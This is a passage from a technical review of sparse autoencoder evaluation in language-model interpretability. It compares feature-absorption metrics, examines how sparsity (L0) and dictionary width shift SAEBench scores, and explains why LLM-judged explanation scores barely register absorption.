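Such cases occur in real SAEs. In an online discussion of Chanin et al.'s paper, co-author Joseph Bloom described tokens on which the main latent fired weakly alongside an absorbing latent, and both affected the model's spelling. The strict rules suit the paper's aim of establishing beyond doubt that absorption happens in real SAEs. They are less suitable for comparing SAEs, because one SAE could get a lower rate than another just by having more partial absorption and fewer complete cases.

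### The projection metric

Chanin and colleagues sketched a more flexible version of the absorption metric. It replaces ablation with projection and counts absorption that is shared among several latents or partial, meaning that the main latents still fire weakly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adopted these changes in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations that they ran on more than 200 SAEs. Chanin and Till, who wrote *Broken Latents*, implemented the absorption part. They dropped ablation so that the metric would work at every layer. They allowed both kinds of absorption because, in some SAEs, most of the cases they inspected were partial, shared or both.

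Let q be the probe's direction, with length 1, and x the activation vector. If latent i fires at strength fᵢ and its decoder column dᵢ has length 1, it contributes fᵢ(dᵢ·q) to the concept's direction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and O the total from the absorbing latents. A token gets a score above zero only under these conditions:

- The probe classifies the token correctly.
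- The main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, so M < x·q.
- The absorbing latents supply at least a share τ_pa of it, so O ≥ τ_pa(x·q).

A latent can count as absorbing only if its contribution is positive and its cosine similarity with the probe is at least τ_ps. If more than A_max latents qualify, only the A_max largest contributions count. The token's score is then

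O / (O + M)

All other tokens score 0, and the SAE's score is the mean over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose an activation contains 10 units of "starts with S". The main latents supply 6 and other latents supply 3, so the score is 3/9, about 0.33. A third of what the SAE represents of the concept comes from latents that a user looking for "starts with S" would not check. The ablation metric would not count this token, because the main latents fire.

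SAEBench plots one minus the score so that higher is better on all of its charts, and this token would appear as 0.67. Other papers report absorption directly, so lower is better. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, gives both the mean score and a full absorption rate, the share of tokens that meet stricter conditions for complete absorption.

### What the published defaults leave out

Karvonen and colleagues list the default settings as τ_pa = 0, τ_ps = −1 and A_max equal to the size of the dictionary. With these values, most of the rules for absorbing latents have no effect:

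- No cosine similarity is below −1, so every latent passes the alignment test.
- O adds up only positive contributions, so it is never below zero and always meets the third condition.
- The number of absorbing latents has no limit.

The remaining conditions are that the probe is right and the main latents fall short. Even a tiny shortfall then produces a positive score if at least one other latent points slightly in the probe's direction, which will nearly always happen. Unrelated directions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so about half of the unrelated latents active on a token will make a small positive contribution.

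These accidental contributions can add up. Suppose the main latents supply 6 of the 6.5 units in an activation. Of the other active latents, 40 contribute 0.1 each and 40 contribute −0.1 each. These contributions cancel, but the formula includes only the positive ones, so O is 4 and the score is 4/10, or 0.40. A small change in the main latents can also change the score a lot. If they had supplied 6.5 units instead of 6, the second condition would have failed and the score would have been 0.

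With the published defaults, the score measures how much of a concept lies outside its main latents, whether because of absorption, undetected splitting, feature hedging or chance overlap. There is still an argument for leaving the thresholds open. Chanin and colleagues note that a limit on what several latents must contribute together is hard to set in a principled way, and any cut-off will exclude some real cases.

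It is also unclear which settings produced a given score. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, say they follow the benchmark's scoring rule but describe a much stricter one. Their rule allows at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, which must together supply at least 40% of the activation's projection. The table applies each set of rules to four invented tokens. It assumes that a latent's ablation effect is proportional to its contribution, and that the absorbing latents in the first three rows pass the 0.1 test.

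| Token | In the activation | From main latents | From other latents | Ablation metric | Published defaults | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent takes over | 10 | 0 | 9, from one latent | counts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two latents take over | 10 | 0 | 4.5 from each of two | doesn't count | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial absorption | 10 | 6 | 3, from one latent | doesn't count | 0.33 | 0 |
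| Chance overlap | 6.5 | 6 | 4 from 40 latents, cancelled by 40 others | doesn't count | 0.40 | 0 |

All three give the same result only for the first token. The stricter rule excludes the chance overlap, but also the partial absorption that the projection metric was designed to detect.

Results from a real model show how much the cosine threshold matters. For a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 60, Dalili and Mahdavi report full absorption on 22.0% of tokens but a mean score of only 11.6%. A token whose main latents are inactive should score 1, so the mean should be at least as high as the full absorption rate. It is probably lower because they require a cosine similarity of 0.1 for the mean score but only 0.025 for full absorption. A token whose absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.05 would then count as fully absorbed but add nothing to the mean. If so, at least a tenth of all tokens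 were of this kind. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents have similarities between about 0.05 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.1 falls in the middle of the normal range.

### The capitalization audit

If both metrics measure the same thing, they should agree on concepts other than first letters. Jakub Dvořák (2026) tested this in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a blog post with public code. Dvořák reproduced first-letter absorption on Gemma Scope SAEs and found comparable rates for last letters, then ran both kinds of metric on whether a token is capitalized.

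The audit's projection measure tests for a single dominant latent outside the main ones, using a dominance ratio of 3. It detected one on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the concept's direction. The 95% confidence intervals (7.7% to 19.1% and 1.4% to 8.1%) just overlap. The ablation metric detected absorption on none of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none of the 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

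Dvořák checked several ordinary explanations for the zeros:

- The larger model might be bad at the task, but it judged capitalization correctly 91% of the time.
- The ablation metric might not work at that layer, but at the same layer and L0 it gave a rate of 4.5% for first letters.
- An accuracy of 91% might be too low for absorption to show up. To test this, Dvořák gave the model fewer or corrupted examples until its first-letter accuracy fell to about 90%. The metric still found absorption on 1.7% to 3.5% of tokens.

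If capitalization were absorbed at the same rate as first letters in that last test, and both rates have the same denominator, about five to ten of the 273 tokens should have shown absorption. Finding none is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The audit shows that the two measures disagree about capitalization, but it doesn't show which is right. Dvořák thinks the projection measure over-reports absorption. Capitalization is common and correlated with many other things, so an SAE with about 16,000 latents may spread it over several of them, and the model may not rely on any one latent that has a large projection. But the ablation metric is known to miss absorption shared by several latents, so if the SAE does spread capitalization this way, the metric could return zero whether or not absorption occurs.

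The scope is also small. Capitalization was the only new property with enough tokens. The others, all-caps words and common suffixes, had between 9 and 33. All the SAEs come from one family, and Dvořák does not show a case where trusting the projection measure would lead to a wrong conclusion. The 12% figure is also not a SAEBench score, although the post calls the measure the SAEBench standard. The published defaults don't require a dominant latent, so they would probably give a higher number.

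As first-letter accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the ablation metric's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection measure stayed at around 60%. The ablation metric therefore partly reflects how well the model does the task, which makes it risky for comparing different models. The two measures also differ by a factor of about twenty, even on first letters, which both were designed for. Some of that gap may come from different denominators, but neither number can be treated as an SAE's definitive absorption rate.

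### Other concepts, other rankings

First letters are an unusual test case because they concern spelling rather than meaning, and because each letter has very many children, most of them rare. SAEBench tests each token in the vocabulary once, so missing a very common word counts no more than missing a rare one. With one main latent per letter, the task also examines only 26 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents, or 0.16%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled tests cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents. They also found substantially different patterns on these tests with Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B, and suspect that the smaller model represents spelling and similar concepts less robustly.

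The broadest test on concepts other than first letters comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who developed an SAE that replaces single decoder directions with small groups of them. They measured absorption for ten families of 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They collected the members from natural text, trained a probe to recognise each family in GPT-2 small's activations, and applied the same thresholds as for first letters.

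The table gives their mean absorption scores for three established designs, all with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. Lower scores are better, and the ranges are standard deviations over three seeds. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the input on its own.

| Design | First letters | Concept families |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% ± 3.0 | 52.7% ± 18.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 55.2% ± 1.4 |
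| Matryoshka | 37.5% ± 3.5 | 46.4% ± 3.6 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the highest absorption on first letters and the lowest on concept families. The TopK result for families varies too much between seeds to rank confidently, but the reversal between BatchTopK and Matryoshka is well beyond the variation between seeds, and it also appears at an L0 of 60. Which of these two designs has less absorption therefore depends on the concepts tested.

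Even the first-letter ranking differs across studies. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of any design on Gemma 2 2B, whereas here they have the most. The studies differ in model, layer, training data and possibly thresholds, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

Labels in the family test are less certain than first-letter labels, because a word such as "May" names a month only in some contexts. Dalili and Mahdavi kept "May" and "March" only in date contexts when they selected latents for a separate steering experiment. The families are also small. The scores come from projection alone, so they show that much of the "month" direction comes from outside the main latents, but not that the model's behaviour depends on that part. The capitalization audit exposed the same gap.

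Both of these tests need someone to choose a concept and label its cases. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching for absorption without labels by using a second SAE at the same layer or a nearby one. An absorbing latent adds both the specific concept and the general one, so ablating it should affect latents in the second SAE that respond to either. Ablating the general latent should affect only those that respond to the general concept. If one latent's effects include all of another's, the pair would be a candidate for absorption. The post offers this as a heuristic argument, and the test may also pick out pairs without absorption, since a composed latent such as "blue square" would show the same overlap with a latent for "blue".

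## Which scores improve and which worsen as L0 falls?

As L0 falls within one SAE design, reconstruction gets worse, and absorption and splitting usually increase. The explanation score usually rises. This score measures how accurately a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict where the latent fires. Most other scores peak at a moderate L0 or keep improving as L0 rises.

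### Reconstruction gets worse

A sparser SAE tends to do worse on reconstruction, the most common standard measure, as well as on absorption. An SAE that can use up to 160 latents on a token can also leave half of them at zero, so its best reconstruction is at least as good as that of an SAE limited to 80.

The confusion probably comes from the sparsity–fidelity frontier, the best reconstruction achieved at each L0. A new design improves the frontier if it reconstructs better than older designs at the same L0. Lowering L0 within a design only moves it along the frontier, making it sparser but its reconstruction worse.

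Loss recovered is a common score for reconstruction. It measures how well the model still predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. A score of 1 means that it predicts as well as before, and 0 means that it does no better than with the activations set to zero. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at many sparsity levels. With an L1 penalty and about 65,000 latents, the score falls from 0.997 at an L0 of 1,924 to 0.979 at an L0 of 107, so the shortfall from 1 grows sevenfold, from 0.003 to 0.021.

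An SAE with a better trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered can still have more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues compared Gated and P-anneal SAEs, two refinements of the L1 design. The Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss, but the P-anneal SAEs consistently had less absorption.

### Precision, recall and the F1 peak

Chanin and colleagues provide the most detailed curves for a single concept. They ran the first-letter task on all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and measured how well each letter's best latent picked out tokens starting with that letter.

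At low L0, these latents had high precision but low recall: they were nearly always right when they fired but missed many cases. At high L0, they caught most cases but also fired on many tokens that start with other letters. Absorption and splitting can both explain the low recall at low L0, but not the low precision at high L0. A likely reason is that firing a latent is penalized less in a dense SAE, so a letter latent can also fire where it only slightly improves the reconstruction.

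Average F1 was highest at an intermediate L0, about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

Absorption can persist at this peak. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 has the same F1, 0.74, as one with the two numbers swapped. The peak is where false positives and missed cases balance, and many missed cases can remain there. The "starts with S" latent that skips "short" comes from an SAE with an L0 of 59, close to the peak for its layer.

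Chanin and colleagues also warn against reading an optimal L0 from these averages, because the best value differs by letter. Many letters have their highest F1 at an L0 of around 30 to 50, but rare letters such as Z do best at the lowest L0 available. False positives may be the reason. Suppose a letter starts only 0.3% of tokens, and its latent catches all of them but also fires on 1% of the rest. The latent's precision is then about 0.23. A rare letter therefore gains more from a latent that has few false positives, even if that latent misses some cases.

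The best L0 also depends on what the latent is used for. When the team replaced one letter's latent with another's to change the model's answer, the edits worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150, well above the F1 peak, although the experiment covered only layers 0 to 9. Absorption could partly explain the difference, because at a higher L0 there are fewer tokens on which the main latent is already inactive.

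### Splitting and absorption

Chanin and colleagues found that the number of latents per letter rises as L0 falls. Their count misses splits into many tiny pieces. If such splits are most common in the sparsest SAEs, the true increase is steeper than the measured one.

The absorption rate also rises as the autoencoders get sparser. The extra splitting doesn't explain this rise. The ablation metric counts absorption only when every main latent is inactive, so detecting more splits makes absorption harder to record.

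The absorption rate has no clear pattern by layer across layers 0 to 17, where the metric works. It varies widely by letter, and an SAE that absorbs one letter heavily may leave another nearly intact. The team also found absorption in SAEs that they trained on two other small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, so the problem isn't specific to Gemma or to JumpReLU. These SAEs provide little evidence about the effect of L0, however. All the Qwen2 SAEs used the same penalty and ended up with an L0 between 25 and 50.

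Dvořák later reproduced the fall in absorption with rising L0 on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. First-letter absorption was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, with a mean of 3.2% across the SAEs. The curve for a token's last letter had the same shape but was somewhat higher at medium and high L0.

Dvořák's rates are about a third of the rates SAEBench reports for its own JumpReLU SAEs. Dvořák thinks this is because Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs better. The metric may also explain part of the difference, since a mean as low as 3.2% probably comes from the ablation metric, which is stricter than SAEBench's. The curve has the same shape under both metrics, so its shape is better evidence than the absolute rates.

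### Eight scores in SAEBench

SAEBench measures more of an SAE's behaviour than the first-letter task does. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs: ReLU (the L1 design), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal and Matryoshka. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640), on both layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

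Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences within a design and width should come mainly from L0. The penalty-based designs often missed their target L0, and some SAEs ended up with an L0 near 1,000. That is far above the 20 to 200 that most researchers use, but these SAEs help show which way each score moves as L0 changes.

The table gives the trends that Karvonen and colleagues describe for Gemma 2 2B.

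| Score | What it tests | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | whether a written description predicts where a latent fires | low L0 |
| Sparse probing | whether a single latent identifies a labelled concept, such as a profession | often moderate L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether ablating a few latents stops a profession classifier from relying on gender | usually an L0 of 20 to 200 |
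| Loss recovered | whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | high L0 |
| Absorption | how much of a first letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones | high L0 |
| RAVEL | whether an edit can move Paris to Japan and leave its language as French | high L0, even above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether ablating one class's latents leaves the classifiers for other classes intact | high L0, even above 400 |

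The eighth score, unlearning, measures whether suppressing some latents removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues describe no simple trend in this score as L0 changes.

They had not expected RAVEL and TPP scores to be best at such a high L0. They hypothesise that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, so an edit to one concept also disturbs others. Composition and absorption would both have that effect. But SCR is closely related to TPP and its scores aren't best at such a high L0, so the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation.

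### The size of the changes

Ghosh and colleagues followed SAEBench's set-up to study how much data an SAE needs. Their results also give all eight scores at six levels of L0. This table covers ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents, trained on 500 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The columns are measured L0 values. Higher is better in every row except absorption, which is shown here as one minus the published score.

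| Score | 1,924 | 1,332 | 804 | 378 | 220 | 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.844 |
| Absorption | 0.212 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 0.436 | 0.503 | 0.518 |
| Loss recovered | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.979 |
| Sparse probing | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.776 |
| SCR | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.146 |
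| RAVEL | 0.683 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.594 | 0.580 | 0.573 |
| TPP | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Unlearning | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.030 |

The explanation score and absorption both rise at every step as L0 falls. Over the whole range, absorption rises by about 0.02 for each 0.01 gain in the explanation score. Latents other than the main ones supply about a fifth of the SAE's representation of a first letter at the densest setting and about half at the sparsest.

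Some of the smaller changes in the table may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench evaluations five times on one unchanged Gemma Scope SAE, with a different random seed each time. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

- For the explanation score the minimum is 0.016, and the table shows a rise of 0.155.
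- For RAVEL it is 0.004, against a fall of 0.110.
- For sparse probing with one latent it is 0.035. The drop from the peak at 378 to the value at 107 is 0.043, so it is probably real, but the peak itself could be anywhere from 220 to 1,924.
- For SCR it is 0.031 when the test ablates ten latents. The figures in the table come from ablating 20, and only the drop at the sparsest setting is larger than that.

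The TPP row is too noisy to interpret. Chanin found that the score's standard deviation was 16% to 39% of its mean when the test ablated only a few latents. The version that ablates 500 latents is worse, because its score falls as an SAE trains. TPP's higher scores at high L0 are therefore much weaker evidence about sparsity than RAVEL's.

These minimums cover only the noise in scoring a fixed SAE, and two training runs with the same settings can differ by more. Absorption has no such minimum. Chanin left it out of the audit because it measures one failure rather than overall quality. But the absorption trend in the ReLU SAEs doesn't depend on any single comparison, since absorption changes in the same direction five times in a row.

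Sparser latents may be easier to describe partly because they fire less often. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, an average latent fires on about one token in 34 at an L0 of 1,924, and on about one in 600 at an L0 of 107. A short description therefore has fewer cases to cover in the sparser SAE. Absorption removed some of the missing cases, but the explanation score still rises.

### Other designs and newer models

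The ReLU results cover a wide range of L0, mostly above the values people use. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 160 or 80, which is closer to normal practice. They also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Qwen3-8B, which is newer and larger than either model in SAEBench. All the SAEs in this table have about 65,000 latents.

| Model and design | L0 | Explanation score | Absorption |
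|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 162 → 81 | 0.792 → 0.831 | 0.077 → 0.250 |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | 167 → 83 | 0.755 → 0.813 | 0.128 → 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 2,004 → 112 | 0.777 → 0.870 | 0.266 → 0.606 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 174 → 87 | 0.838 → 0.866 | 0.129 → 0.120 |
| Qwen3-8B, JumpReLU | 179 → 88 | 0.823 → 0.867 | 0.059 → 0.167 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 1,998 → 408 | 0.683 → 0.717 | 0.341 → 0.712 |
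| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 362 → 268 | 0.778 → 0.783 | 0.106 → 0.218 |
| Pythia-160M, JumpReLU | 410 → 322 | 0.739 → 0.752 | 0.118 → 0.263 |

On Gemma 2 2B, lowering L0 from about 160 to 80 makes absorption two to three times as high in both designs. The explanation score also rises, by 0.04 to 0.06, so choosing between these two settings on explanation scores alone would favor the SAE with more absorption.

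An SAE's design affects absorption about as much as its L0 does. The ReLU SAE in the previous table has an absorption score of 0.518 at an L0 of around 100, while the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs score 0.250 and 0.271 at a lower L0. The scores of Matryoshka SAEs stay close to zero at both settings on this model.

ReLU SAEs show nearly the same pattern on Qwen3-8B as on Gemma. The explanation score and absorption both rise at each of the six levels, and the final absorption score is higher than on Gemma. BatchTopK's explanation score also improves when L0 halves, but its absorption does not change. With one SAE per setting, it is hard to tell whether BatchTopK behaves differently on this model or one of the two runs was unusual.

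TPP also changes direction on Qwen3-8B, where the ReLU SAEs' score rises at every step, from 0.066 to 0.211, as L0 falls from 2,004 to 112. Karvonen and colleagues' finding on Gemma that TPP is better at high L0 therefore does not hold in general.

On Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends as on Gemma for reconstruction, but not for their tests with labelled concepts. In the figures from Ghosh and colleagues for Pythia-160M, absorption still increases a lot as L0 falls in the three designs above, but the explanation score barely improves. It rises by only 0.005 for BatchTopK and 0.013 for JumpReLU, both below Chanin's minimum of 0.016. Among ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents, lowering L0 from 1,145 to 163 raises absorption from 0.085 to 0.440, but the explanation score only from 0.713 to 0.727.

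The Pythia rows also show why comparisons should use the measured L0 rather than the target. Ghosh and colleagues set BatchTopK to 80 latents per token, but the SAE with 65,000 latents used an average of 268 during evaluation, because far more latents than intended passed the fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training. Using the target would have made that SAE look about three times as sparse as it was.

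### Width is a separate change

A wider dictionary also tends to increase absorption, so its effect is easy to confuse with that of a lower L0. But a wider dictionary generally improves reconstruction, whereas a lower L0 worsens it.

Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging over those with an L0 between 40 and 200. Loss recovered and explanation scores generally rose with width in all seven designs. Absorption worsened with width in all seven, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The same happened in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Chanin and colleagues also found more absorption at 65,000 latents than at 16,000, and their letter edits worked better with the narrower SAEs.

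This may be because, as in the toy models, a child feature can absorb its parent only if the child has its own latent. A dictionary with 4,000 latents has room for only a few that represent single words such as "short", but one with 65,000 has room for thousands, and a letter latent may fail to fire on any of those words.

The gain in explanation scores is less certain than the rise in absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at nearly identical L0, which removes the need to average over different sparsity levels. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B as width goes from about 16,000 to 65,000:

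| Design and L0 | Explanation score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, about 80 | 0.821 → 0.831 | 0.093 → 0.250 |
| BatchTopK, about 160 | 0.800 → 0.792 | 0.025 → 0.077 |
| JumpReLU, about 83 | 0.822 → 0.813 | 0.135 → 0.271 |
| JumpReLU, about 167 | 0.775 → 0.755 | 0.048 → 0.128 |

Absorption at least doubles in every row. The explanation score rises in only one row, and its only change larger than 0.016 is a decrease. The SAEBench gain may come mostly from the step between 4,000 and 16,000 latents, which Ghosh and colleagues didn't test. The two teams also used different training text. Users can't count on a wider SAE having latents that are easier to describe.

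These results also suggest that lower firing rates don't fully explain why sparser SAEs score better. Quadrupling the width at a fixed L0 makes the average latent fire a quarter as often, as would cutting L0 to a quarter. If rare firing alone made latents easy to describe, the wider SAEs should have scored clearly higher.

SCR also gets worse as width increases in most designs. One possible reason, unrelated to absorption, is that the test ablates a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. But when Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with budgets from 5 to 500 latents, SCR still fell with width in most designs. They suspect that splitting and absorption have spread each concept over more latents than the test removes.

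Greater width and greater sparsity also add to each other's effect on absorption. In the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma, the absorption score is 0.053 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 1,290, and almost ten times as high with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 107.

### Training can hide absorption

Comparisons of L0 or width can also be misleading if the SAEs are not equally well trained. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU. They then improved how they trained ReLU SAEs and repeated the comparison. By March 2025, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team believes the earlier ReLU SAEs had less absorption because many of their latents were dead (they never fired). Dead latents can't absorb anything, so those SAEs probably behaved like much narrower ones.

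More training data also raises absorption in sparse SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues trained each SAE on 5 million activations and on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80, the absorption score was 0.101 with 5 million activations and 0.250 with 500 million. At the same target, the score also rose with more data for the narrower BatchTopK SAE and both JumpReLU SAEs. At a target L0 of 160, however, it fell in three of the four cases.

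The effect of extra training data bears on whether absorption is an optimum of the training objective or a poor solution that better training would avoid. At an L0 of 80, the extra data increased absorption, as one would expect if it were an optimum. At 160, more latents can be active, so absorption has less benefit, which could explain the mixed results there. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each figure comes from a single training run.

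## Why do explanation scores miss absorption?

An explanation score usually tests a latent on text where it fires and on random text, most of which is unrelated to the latent's concept. Absorption makes a latent fail to fire on some text that does contain its concept, and such text rarely appears in the test. Narrow latents are also easier to describe than general ones, so splitting can raise an SAE's average score.

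### The 14-sequence test

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues score a sample of 1,000 non-dead latents from each SAE. They run 2 million tokens through the model and collect sequences on which each latent fires. Some contain the latent's highest activations, and others are drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. They then mark the activating tokens and ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe what the sequences have in common.

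GPT-4o-mini then acts as a judge. It receives the description and 14 unmarked sequences in shuffled order:

- 2 with the latent's highest activations
- 2 drawn with a probability that rises with activation strength
- 10 drawn at random

The judge predicts which of the 14 sequences activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes these short sequences as 21-token windows, usually with the strongest activation in the middle.

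Latent 6510 fires on words that start with S but skips "short". Its description will probably be "words that start with S", because the latent fired on such a word in every sequence shown to the describing model. The four activating test sequences fit this description for the same reason. The word "short" can lower the score only if it appears in one of the ten random sequences. Even then, the score doesn't drop if the sequence contains another S word on which the latent fires, because the sequence counts as active.

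The test also doesn't measure what a latent adds to the reconstruction. Latent 1085 fires on "short", so the description "the word 'short'" would score highly. The latent's decoder column also contains the "starts with S" direction, but the test doesn't use the decoder column.

This procedure is a form of detection scoring, in which a judge decides whether a whole passage activates a latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls detection one of the two dominant approaches, along with simulation, in which a language model predicts the activation on every token. Some evaluations use no inactive text. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o scored latents using only their top-activating contexts, so passages where a latent should have fired but didn't could not affect the score.

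### What a missed case costs

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates absorption with a latent that fires on seven of ten cases of its concept. Suppose that the concept occurs in 5% of random sequences, at most once in each, and that the judge always applies the description correctly. The expected number of wrong predictions is

10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.15

With 14 sequences per test, this lowers the expected score by about 0.011. In about 86% of tests, none of the ten random sequences contains a missed case, so the latent gets a perfect score. Even if every latent in an SAE had a gap this large, the average would fall by less than 0.016, the smallest difference between two SAEs that Chanin considers likely to be real.

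False activations lower the score much more. If 30% of the latent's activations had nothing to do with its description, and these were spread evenly over all activation strengths, the four activating sequences would produce 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 wrong predictions. That would lower the score by 0.086, eight times as much.

The cost of a gap depends heavily on how common the concept is:

| Random sequences containing the concept | Share of these that the latent misses | Expected fall in score |
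|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.0002 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.011 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.032 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.107 |

The score can therefore reflect absorption in a very common concept. But such a concept often occurs more than once in a sequence, and if the feature activates on one occurrence, the score won't reflect its failure to activate on another.

A larger test doesn't solve this. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced detection scoring for SAEs and used 100 activating and 100 non-activating sequences. They argue that the non-activating sequences let the score measure recall as well as precision. But in the example above, their test would produce about 1.5 wrong predictions out of 200, which would lower the score by less than 0.01. More sequences make the score less noisy, but missed cases still barely lower it.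 Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that how they select non-activating examples needs more work.

### Accuracy and rare concepts

Using accuracy is part of the problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 metrics for comparing a unit's activity with a description. One test kept a concept's correct labels and added an equal number of false ones at random, so the concept appeared twice as common as it was. For the metric, this is equivalent to a latent that misses half of its concept. A good metric's score should fall noticeably for nearly every unit.

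In their experiments, accuracy fell noticeably for only about 70% of units. Correlation fell noticeably for 99.9%, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the most strongly activating inputs. SAEBench uses accuracy and includes far more activating text than a random sample would, so it combines two choices that failed this check.

F1 passed because it ignores the many inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. A latent that has no false positives and fires on 70% of the concept's cases has an F1 of 0.82, while its expected SAEBench score in the example is 0.989. However, computing F1 requires labelling a representative sample with enough cases of the concept. For a concept that appears once in a thousand sequences, this means labelling many thousands of sequences.

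### Why splitting can raise the average

A latent that fires on one word is easy to describe completely, while a latent for a broad concept needs a description that covers many different cases without covering too much. Suppose ten latents each score 0.80, and one of them splits into five narrow latents that each score 0.95. The average score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 across the resulting 14 latents, although the SAE represents nothing new and has lost a general latent.

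A poor description lowers a narrow latent's score only slightly. If a latent covers a tenth of a concept but its description names the whole concept, as in the third row of the table, the score drops by about 0.03. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) makes a related point about duplicate descriptions. In the collection it studies, 100 other latents share the label "plural nouns" with its example latent. Detection scoring tests each latent separately, so it cannot show whether a description applies to one latent or many.

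Lower L0 also makes the random sequences easier to judge. An average latent activates about 0.6 times per random 21-token sequence in the densest ReLU SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, and about 0.035 times in the sparsest. When none of the random sequences activates a latent, a judge can score 0.71 without using the description by answering "no" for all 14 sequences. This probably contributes to the rise in explanation scores as L0 falls, but it is unclear how much, because wider SAEs at the same L0 have the same advantage and studies disagree on whether they score higher.

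### What the scores do measure

Explanation scores correlate with people's judgements of how good a description is. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text, using 700 passages in total. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores, in which the judge decides whether the correct tokens are marked. SAE latents also score much higher than a model's individual neurons. This is useful evidence for someone who wants to know what a latent means when it fires. But the raters judged only the passages they were shown, so their agreement with the scores is little evidence about passages where the latent should have fired and did not.

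The scores are less useful for choosing between SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues note that statistically significant differences were hard to find in earlier comparisons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, on both models and all four types of score tested. Design accounted for at most 11% of the variation, in detection scoring on Apertus, where the source of the text accounted for 50%.

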